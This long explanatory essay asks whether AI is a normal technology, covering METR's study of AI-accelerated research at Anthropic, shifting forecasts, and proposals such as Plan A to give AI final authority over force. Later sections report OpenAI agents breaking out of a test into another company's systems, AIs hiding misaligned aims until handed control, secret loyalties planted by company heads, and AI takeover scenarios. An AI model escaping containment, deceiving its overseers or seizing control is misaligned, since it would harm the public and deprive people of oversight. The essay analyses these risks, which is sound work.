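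Falling prices would speed the adoption of AI. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. They add that once AI does the other tasks, those that still need a human would slow down the whole process, giving firms a strong reason to automate them too.

Narayanan replies that somebody has to be accountable for the result. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI may face a malpractice suit and lose a licence, and regulators approve medical devices on their own schedule. A company staffed by AI would face the same rules when it tried to sell to a hospital. Changing those rules requires agreement among many people, and even an obvious improvement can take decades. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the well-known cost of not replacing it. Adoption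 also depends on whether the public trusts an AI's decisions.

Faster work doesn't always produce more value, either. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute can draft ten times as many documents, the court has more to read and the dispute may take just as long. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes such arms races in law and scientific research. It adds that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside limits keep the slow parts slow.

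These barriers are high where the law requires a named person to sign, as in medicine, and low in advertising or software. They are also human choices, and competition may lead people to change them. An insurer might charge a clinic less for using an AI that misses fewer cancers than its doctors do. A country that relaxed its rules might attract firms from one that didn't. Courts and legislatures face less competition than businesses, so governing may change later than most other work.

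Legal accountability also doesn't guarantee that a person makes the decision. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that chief executives will leave most of a company's big decisions to AI. The executive would still be responsible, like the duty manager who approves three hundred recommendations in a shift. The post's author reasonably asks why anyone would call such a technology normal.

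### What would tell the two views apart

According to the same post, Narayanan has said he would change his mind if he saw a general assistant that works without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Muse and its competitors are attempts at one. Records of what people delegate to them, unlike sales figures, might show whether they qualify, particularly if people stop checking the results.

A more direct measure is the time between an AI gaining an ability and people relying on it. Microsoft's system already diagnoses simulated patients better than generalists do. If hospitals in 2036 still require a doctor to approve every test it orders, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about medicine. If many hospitals drop that requirement within two or three years, and people come to rely on the next ability even sooner, the comparison with electricity will have failed.

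The difference should appear first in software, where AI has gone furthest. On the slow view, firms will keep employing engineers to decide what to build and to take responsibility for it. If the number of engineers fell sharply while the amount of software kept growing, that would suggest AI had taken over those parts of the job too. The missing white-collar jobs could become better evidence if researchers compared firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that hardly use it. So far, the published totals can't separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that has happened since the pandemic.

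Forecasting offers a cleaner test because Narayanan and Kapoor have already made a prediction about it. An AI that repeatedly and clearly beat trained teams equipped with simple software at predicting elections would refute that prediction, whatever happened to the economy. The Remote Labor Index could test their larger claim if someone also tracked what freelancers earn. If AI came to succeed on nearly all of the index's projects and freelancers in those fields still earned as much several years later, that would support the slow view. A collapse in their earnings within months would support its critics.

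## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

People who expect a sudden leap and people who expect slow change can agree that AI helps to build AI. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The two groups disagree about how much this speeds up progress and whether the effect grows with each generation. Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence came from AI companies.

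### What the companies report

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Engineers were also merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In October, Infobae reported, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude's share had passed 90 per cent and that each engineer's daily output of code was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

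Research takes more than code, so none of these figures measures how much faster it goes. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the research group METR, tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implied for research output. Every standard economic model he used suggested that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could produce. For example, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles the output. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as it had been before 2025, which is doubtful because models can easily write long-winded code. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and Anthropic says its own figures probably overstate the gain.

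Anthropic also grades its research work by how much of it AI does, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but did not work fully alone in any area. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the time, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

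The change over six months is striking, but the index has weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI's work, and other companies don't yet use the same scale. The index also counts tasks rather than time, so if the tasks Claude can't lead are the slow ones, research as a whole will speed up much less than the index suggests.

Employees report the largest gains. In the spring, the typical respondent to an Anthropic survey of 130 people estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it. By October, staff using the company's strongest internal model estimated about 12 times as much in informal polls, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

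METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In the spring of 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their normal work and estimated how long each would take, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI on. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that AI made them 19 per cent slower, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is a poor guide to whether AI helps now. But it showed that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

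In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR still runs its own surveys. In an account of one, METR (2026) calls them a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and says their most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

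METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four of its researchers studied Anthropic from the inside. They saw data on unreleased models' test scores, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR published its findings on 5 November, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German.

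METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For a single estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of ability, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR considered the result more uncertain than this interval implied, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

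Larger training runs can't easily explain the change, because METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* If so, METR's central figures imply that Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and that AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

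Most of this came from people using AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of the gain, though there were signs they would soon matter more. Kaplan's December 2026 account, which credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability, is consistent with METR's finding about compute. But it doesn't show how many of the better algorithms AI found, so it can't confirm the 80 per cent figure.

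METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within a year, such as a shortage of data or of compute for training or experiments. It saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

Anthropic broadly agreed. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A few days earlier, the company had disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it had already done so. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated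 the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much weight the study can bear

Few outsiders can check METR's work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it themselves. METR could state its conclusions freely, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on them for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this dependence makes critics doubt whether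 METR can act as a check on Anthropic.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test, including three that the company finished training between July and October 2026. Without the newest model, Anthropic had put its acceleration at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone looking only at released models could conclude that the company had made one large jump, with the first Mythos model, and had otherwise kept to its old pace.

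METR gives several reasons why 1.9 might be too high. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and developers can train models most effectively on those tasks. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace for those years had been 1.3 times Anthropic's, the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's released models came from catching up with its rivals.

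The estimate could equally be too low. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think money explains more of the acceleration than METR does. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it, that each step in ability has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR's finding about compute doesn't refute theirs, because it concerns training runs, and a company can also spend money on experiments, data and staff.

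Part of this disagreement is about how to classify the same work. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of copies of Claude as research assistants, an economist may count the cost as spending, while METR may count the results as AI's contribution. Both can be right about the past, but their forecasts would differ if the spending stopped growing, since the gains would then have to come from better assistants alone.

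### Whether the loop could keep itself going

In September 2026, before METR's report appeared, Naam tried to work out whether AI could keep improving itself without ever more outside help. He concluded that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to accelerate.

He starts from diminishing returns at every step of the loop. Each increase in a model's ability speeds up research less than the last, each new idea takes more research effort, and faster progress requires exponentially more computing and money. These losses multiply, so small ones at each step add up to a large one over the whole loop. If, to take invented numbers, the loop had three steps and each passed on half the gain it received, an improvement of eight units would come back as one, and the loop would need to be eight times as strong to sustain itself. If each step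 passed on 80 per cent, the loop would need to be only about twice as strong. Such an estimate is therefore very sensitive to the returns assumed at each step.

Naam also uses OpenAI's records of the tasks its researchers give to AI. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they completed 80 per cent of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. In newer figures, which Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible tasks, that length was 16 minutes at OpenAI in the autumn and about nine at Google. Standard benchmarks had suggested lengths 33 and 41 times greater.

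Part of that gap arises because METR's benchmark records how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for this, benchmarks overstate how long AI can work alone on real research. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict.

Running more agents may not close the gap. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with agents working in parallel and finds that they solve many problems faster but gain much less on the hardest ones. He considers these returns among the most steeply diminishing he has examined, though he has less data than he would like. If a self-sustaining loop needs conceptual breakthroughs, then running many more copies of a model that can't make them may not help.

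METR's report directly weakens one of Naam's arguments. In September he could say that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but it has shown one since November. If AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.6 while people still direct the work, the loop there is probably stronger than he supposed. But METR measured only one part of the loop, how much AI currently adds to research. It did not measure how much the resulting improvement would speed up the next round. The range of five to ten is probably out of date, and nobody has published a figure to replace it.

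His evidence about short tasks still holds, because it measures how long an assistant can work alone, not how much it speeds up research. An assistant that can't be left alone for more than fifteen minutes may still double a researcher's output, just as a calculator helps an accountant without being able to do the accounts. But the evidence does suggest that people are still essential to that faster pace.

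The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that to change abruptly. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does best, since both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce results that can be checked. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. Patel estimates that an automated researcher working day and night would do about 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher. The analogy is weakest on checking, because a computer can verify a proof in minutes or hours, whereas checking a new training method may require an expensive training run.

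### How the forecasts moved

METR's report changed several well-known forecasts within days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system that can take over AI research from people, in about 2030, but his median is now 2027. He and his colleagues say the report was the biggest single reason they changed their forecasts. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration in benchmark trends only about a 4 per cent chance. Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions, thinks many who changed their minds should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same trend.

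Paul Christiano's tone has changed since 2018, when he gave the gradual view its standard definition. He said in November that there was a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, whose board he sits on. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date forward. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's own figures on how much research Claude leads.

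| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, all authors | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | A little under 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leading Anthropic's research | Mid-2027, and plausibly near-full automation by the end of the year |
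| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Christiano | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government | A "reasonable chance" within six months |

These dates refer to different events. A laboratory could automate its research in 2027 and still need years to automate accountancy. Christiano was estimating the chance of a disaster, not when AI would reach a given level of ability. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if no system close to an automated researcher existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

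The forecasts aren't independent either. Several changed largely because of one report about one company, and the report's central estimate comes from a handful of unreleased models. If later evidence brought METR's figure down to 1.3, those forecasts would probably all move back. Lifland's summary also goes slightly beyond the report by attributing all of a nearly twofold acceleration to AI, while METR attributed about four-fifths of it to AI.

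### Why one doubling doesn't show a runaway

If AI doubled the pace of research once and then stopped adding to it, each year from then on would bring what used to be two years' worth of progress, which is fast but not explosive. Progress would become explosive only if the extra progress raised the pace again, with each increase coming sooner than the last.

In the year its pace increased, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. Suppose for simplicity that this progress doubled the pace, and that AI caused the whole increase. What happens next depends on how much more progress it takes to double the pace again.

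| Progress needed for each new doubling of the pace | Time to the next doubling | Time to the one after |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 1 year | 6 months |
| Twice as much as for the last | 2 years | 2 years |
| Four times as much as for the last | 4 years | 8 years |

In the top row, the intervals keep halving and the pace grows without limit within two years. In the middle row, the pace doubles every two years for as long as the pattern holds. In the bottom row, progress keeps accelerating, but more and more slowly. All three are consistent with a single doubling, so METR's study can't distinguish between them. Even in the top row, the pace would eventually be limited by the minimum time it takes to train and test a new system, a limit Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

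Observing a second doubling would therefore be much more informative than estimating the first more precisely. If METR or another group repeated the study in 2027 with the same index, it could test whether the next rise in pace took more progress than the last. The comparison should include other companies, and tasks that a computer can't check. Measures of pace can diverge, as OpenAI's pretraining loss and overall ability scores have since early 2026. OpenAI has nevertheless proposed that companies use pretraining loss as a common measure, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

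Researchers also need to separate AI's contribution to progress from that of money. A company could, for example, run a trial that randomly assigns research teams either the newest model or last year's, with equal staff and computing power. If the gap between the two groups widened with each new generation of models, that would be strong evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The trial would have to last long enough to compare finished research rather than lines of code, and a company facing competition may not want to hold some of its teams back.

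Another test is to update estimates of r, the returns to research, since a value above 1 would be evidence for a runaway. Past estimates, such as Forethought's in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, counted human researchers because they did nearly all the work. At Anthropic, the count would now have to include tens of thousands of agents, and nobody has settled how many agents are equivalent to one researcher.

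Until AI can work without people, the time people have available also limits how far the pace can rise. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that critics too often confuse the long-standing use of AI to improve AI with handing over control of its development. Two fairly simple measurements would reveal such a handover. One is the share of research at AL5, which was zero in August, and the other is the length of real research tasks that models complete without help. If that length rose from 16 minutes to several weeks, Naam's best evidence that people are still essential would no longer hold.

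## The view that one AI system should hold final authority

If AI begins to do its own research without people, they will have to decide what else it may do on its own. Some writers think that a single AI system, or several acting as one, should have final authority over war, weapons and other threats to everyone. They want it to prevent disasters that rival governments, acting separately, may fail to prevent, but few of them want it to run the economy or daily life. The most detailed recent version of this view is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which governments hand final control over force to AI in about 2040.

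Much of the vocabulary comes from Bostrom, whose 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to stop any threat to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It need not govern closely, since it could have the power to intervene in everything but use it only once a century.

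### What a single authority could do

A single authority could end arms races by changing what each side gains from them. Suppose two countries can each build a dangerous weapon or refrain. Each scores 3 if both refrain and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever its rival does, a country scores one point more by building, so both build and end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Suppose an authority that neither can defy then takes 2 points from any country that builds. Each country now scores one point more by refraining, whatever its rival does, so both refrain and score 3.

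A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies the same reasoning to AI. In simple two-player models, America and China can each gain by developing an AI more powerful than is good for both, even if both understand the danger. Another commenter answers that countries sometimes honour a commitment even when they would gain by cheating, which is true, but they do not do so reliably. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

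Both sides would also have to trust the enforcer, and neither would accept the other's army. They might find an AI easier to trust than a human general, because they could inspect its training and test it on thousands of imaginary disputes before giving it any power.

A single authority could also stop terrorists and careless laboratories, which treaties don't bind. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball might be a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen. Ordinary policing would almost certainly fail to prevent its use. Existing safeguards against nuclear war are weak as well. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that the alarm was false.

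Bostrom stated the simplest objection in the 2006 essay. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and nobody outside can fix it.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system by how much they do on their own. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and decides for itself how to pursue it. A tool, such as route-planning software, has no goals.

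A health ministry that wants to prevent pandemics could ask an oracle which viruses are most likely to spread to humans, tell a genie to make a vaccine against one of them, or use a tool to calculate how many doses each town needs. A sovereign would need no further requests. For as long as its mandate lasted, it would watch for outbreaks and close a market or a laboratory when it saw fit.

Oracles and genies leave power with whoever operates them, even though they sound safer than a sovereign. Bostrom warned that an oracle could give its owner a decisive advantage, which the owner might not use for the common good. Engineers could design a sovereign to ignore later orders from anyone, including themselves. That would protect the world from a corrupt operator, but it would also stop an honest one from correcting a mistake.

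The categories overlap in practice. A genie ordered to "prevent war" has a task that never ends, so it is nearly a sovereign. A powerful tool that searches for any plan that meets a target may return one with side effects its user never considered.

### Acting on what people would want

A sovereign AI needs a goal, and Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal for one in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write their own morality into the machine, or the machine to obey whatever people happened to ask for.

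The process begins by correcting one person's mistakes of fact. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chose A, but he wants the diamond, so a helpful machine gives him B.

The AI then extrapolates further, to a Fred who has learned and reflected a great deal, and records how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky called it "spread" when Fred might develop in several directions, so that no single prediction is reliable. "Muddle" means even the wiser Fred contradicts himself. "Distance" measures how hard it would be for the present Fred to understand or accept the answer.

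After doing this for everyone, the AI looks for coherence, meaning wishes that many people would hold strongly and few would strongly oppose. Yudkowsky thought it should be fairly easy for our wiser selves to stop us from doing something we would regret, but much harder for them to impose a benefit we can't yet understand.

Some conflicts would disappear as the AI corrected false beliefs. Suppose farmers want a dam that fishing villages oppose. If some farmers support it only because they wrongly think it will prevent floods, they would stop supporting it once the AI corrected them. But other farmers might still put irrigation first however much they learned, and some villagers might still put the river first. In that case their wishes would not cohere, and the AI would have no mandate to build the dam or to ban it. Leaving the matter alone wouldn't be neutral, though, because it would favour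 whichever side would have won without the AI.

How much such an AI would do therefore depends on how much human disagreement comes from ignorance, which nobody knows. If most of it does, the AI could act on many questions. If people would still disagree about God, liberty and family after any amount of thought, the AI might find agreement on little more than preventing extinction.

Yudkowsky wanted the process to include everybody, so that nobody would have a reason to fight over who built the machine. This is an advantage over any list of values that one country might write. But people may not accept the verdict of versions of themselves they don't recognise. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one commenter reports that people commonly say a version of themselves that had thought for a thousand years might be alien, and that they don't promise to side with it. The commenter would have the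 AI work out what those future selves would do if they were trying to help the present one, and act only where many simulated futures agree. The commenter also wants a paragraph that would make the idea sound fair to an ordinary intelligent reader, but doesn't have one. Yudkowsky later advised against attempting anything so ambitious with the first powerful AI.

### Guardians with narrower duties

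Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a more modest guardian in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). His AI Nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its task, and help end disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

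The Nanny would also have to give up power within 200 years. Goertzel meant it to hand over to a more intelligent AI, once people understood better how to make one, so humans would not return to power. The Nanny would control a worldwide surveillance network and a very large force of robots. This fits poorly with the limits on its role, since only its own inhibitions would keep it from exceeding them.

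In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagined several futures with a superintelligence in charge. Three of them differ mainly in how much the AI controls.

| Scenario | What the AI does | What people would notice | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Nudges events in secret to make people happier while they still feel in control | So little that many doubt it exists | Rescue from disasters that only an obvious miracle could prevent |
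| Benevolent dictator | Runs society openly under strict rules, with regions for different ways of life | Comfort and constant surveillance | Self-government |
| Gatekeeper | Stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible | Very little, unless they try to build one | Whatever a second superintelligence could have achieved |

The gatekeeper has the narrowest purpose, but it may have to watch people almost as closely as the dictator does. If a superintelligence could one day run on modest hardware, the gatekeeper would need to monitor every laboratory, and perhaps every home.

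### Plan A

*AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story. Its authors expect superintelligence to arrive in about 2030 if the recommendation isn't followed. In the story, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in the late 2020s to stop automated AI research from accelerating out of control. Each country regulates its own companies and can inspect the other's data centres, and the companies publish how they train their most advanced models. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the change over many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year.

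In the early 2030s the two countries raise the permitted level of AI ability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Nobody fully trusts these AIs yet, so their operators confine them to secure data centres, where other AIs and people monitor them. The countries pause at this level because these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

The AIs spend much of the pause working on alignment. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he isn't sure that human researchers could solve it in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Together they would put in 100 billion researcher-years every year, though that figure greatly overstates their useful work if Naam is right that extra agents help least with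 the hardest problems. The pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

Once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, which the authors guess might happen around 2040, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government, meaning final control over force and the most basic rules. Humans keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. Alexander supports the handover because the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or the collapse of the deal, would come from people. At that point the AIs are still about as capable as top human experts, and they decide when to become more capable. In the story they begin almost at once, but Alexander says people should let them wait until 2100 if they need to.

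Plan A doesn't put one machine in charge. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He expects the AIs to settle conflicts by bargaining. If their joint decisions about force were final, they would still form a singleton in Bostrom's sense. *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, a sympathetic guide, calls the handover by far the most speculative part of the scenario. The authors put the chance that anything like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

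### A coup and a launch order

Suppose that in 2044 an American president loses an election, refuses to leave office and orders the army to close Congress. When foreign governments protest, he orders a nuclear launch.

Today an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Officers check that the order is authentic but have no formal role in judging whether it is wise. Some might refuse, but that would depend on their courage. Under Plan A, an AI controls the missiles and refuses the order. The robots that do much of the army's work by then also stay where they are. The president can still sign a budget or appoint an ambassador until his term ends, because those acts belong to the policy layer.

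Alexander's example, a coup followed by a launch "for no reason", is an easy case. The decision is harder if both candidates claim to have won an election. To refuse to help a usurper, the AI must decide who the usurper is, so an AI given control of missiles also becomes the final judge of elections, though nobody assigned it that task.

Some coups also deserve to succeed. In April 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship, and a year later the country held free elections. An AI that blocked every coup would have kept the dictatorship in power, while one that allowed only good coups would be deciding which governments deserve to survive.

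Nuclear deterrence depends on a credible threat to retaliate, and a country whose AI would never launch cannot make one. Handing control of nuclear weapons to an AI is therefore much safer if every nuclear power does it at the same time, which is one reason for a joint deal. It would also mean revising what Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A system that could only block a launch would come closer to honouring that agreement.

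### Whether a veto over force would stay limited

*Pause at least after unipolarity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, held by a misaligned AI, a victorious country or a coalition formed under Plan A. Its author prefers the coalition and hopes it would leave countries sovereign over everything except military matters and more powerful AI.

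Those two exceptions cover a great deal, since even collecting a tax can require force. If the AI decides when anyone may use force, it could in principle block almost any policy. The people who draft policy would soon learn what the AI would allow and might stop proposing anything else, in which case the AI would shape laws without formally rejecting any proposals.

People could narrow the veto by listing the acts it covers, such as launching nuclear weapons, releasing engineered diseases and attacking another country. A short list leaves tax collection to ordinary police, but a clever enough plotter would look for a way to seize power that wasn't on it, which gives people a reason to lengthen the list.

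Alexander replies that fully aligned AIs would leave policy to humans because they would want to. That may be right, but the boundary between the layers would then depend on the AIs' motives. If the deal fails before the handover, the governments can undo much of what they have built, but afterwards nobody else would have the force to make the AIs retreat. Whether any design could let people take such power back is a separate question.

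*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, shows how an AI might enforce a treaty impartially but serve other AIs instead of humans. In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty, and a commenter expects it to use robotic police against anyone who breaks the terms. A reader on the project's blog objected that it was an illusion to think humans would still be in charge of the system.

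### Whose values go in

Plan A proposes that people spend the years before the handover deciding how far the AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths on their own. The choice would have mattered in the Portuguese case, where an obedient AI would have defended the regime, while one that followed the general will might have stood aside.

Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan overlooks how AI could concentrate power in China's party-state. A deal that kept the two countries level could still leave Chinese citizens far weaker against their own government. If the AIs then protected every existing government from overthrow, the Communist Party could stay in power forever.

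Naam objects to Plan A's controls on computing and research, which come before any handover. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he grants that the plan's authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks their proposals violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He wants power to stay divided among companies, citizens and governments. Mowshowitz answers that Naam offers no plan for keeping it divided once machines are more capable than people at nearly everything. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, adds that critics of Plan A seldom treat superintelligence itself as a threat to divided power. He thinks their objections make complete sense if AI is a normal technology, but none if superintelligence could arrive by 2030.

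A few people might also secretly give the AI their own values. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how the head of an AI company could order systems with a secret loyalty, which they would pass on to the systems they helped build, including military ones. Giving the sovereignty layer to such an AI would be a coup. Plan A's main defence is to make companies publish their methods, so that outsiders could look for hidden loyalties and several companies in several countries would have equally capable AIs to check one another. That probably offers better protection than today's secrecy, though Forethought warns that secret loyalties could be very hard to detect.

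### If alignment is slightly wrong

An AI with final authority could do great harm without ill will if its makers left something out of its goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a system optimising some of the things we care about will often push the rest to extremes. An AI that counted violent deaths correctly but gave too little weight to privacy might put a camera in every bedroom to prevent killings, and could accurately report how many lives it had saved.

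A system that can only refuse to fire missiles has much less room to make this kind of mistake, which is the best argument for keeping its powers narrow. But a guardian that has to stop plots before they succeed must search for them, and it can do so too aggressively.

Testing may not find the error. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, but developers could see that failure and learn from it. Kokotajlo worries more about failures that stay hidden. A capable AI that knew its aims differed from ours might behave well until it no longer needed to, and an obvious time to stop behaving well would be when it was given control of the world's weapons. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments carried out Plan A, but he defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

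Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts that the research during the pause would succeed. In remarks that Mowshowitz collects, he says that people working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He says the honest answer would probably be to stop, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He prefers a full shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to choose one.

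Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise drafts of the scenario, wants a slower handover, and its authors agree that slower would be better if the deal could last. In an invented example, handing over now carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, ten more years of research would halve that risk, and the world runs a 1 per cent risk of some other catastrophe each year until the handover. Handing over now gives a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while waiting gives 0.99^10 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent. If the yearly risk is only 0.2 per cent, waiting is better, at 93 per cent. Much of the disagreement about timing depends on the handover risk and the yearly risk, and nobody can measure either well. The calculation also treats the two kinds of disaster as equally bad, although people might recover from a war but not from a permanent ruler.

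People may never get to choose whether to hand over power to an AI system. A commenter on *AI 2040* finds it hard to believe that people would still be free to choose after ten years with millions of human-level AIs. Another participant replied that governments should pause at a lower level of capability if human-level AIs could not be contained, and that the same scenario would take more years if alignment took longer. This reply works only if people notice in time that containment has failed.

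### Errors that could last for ever

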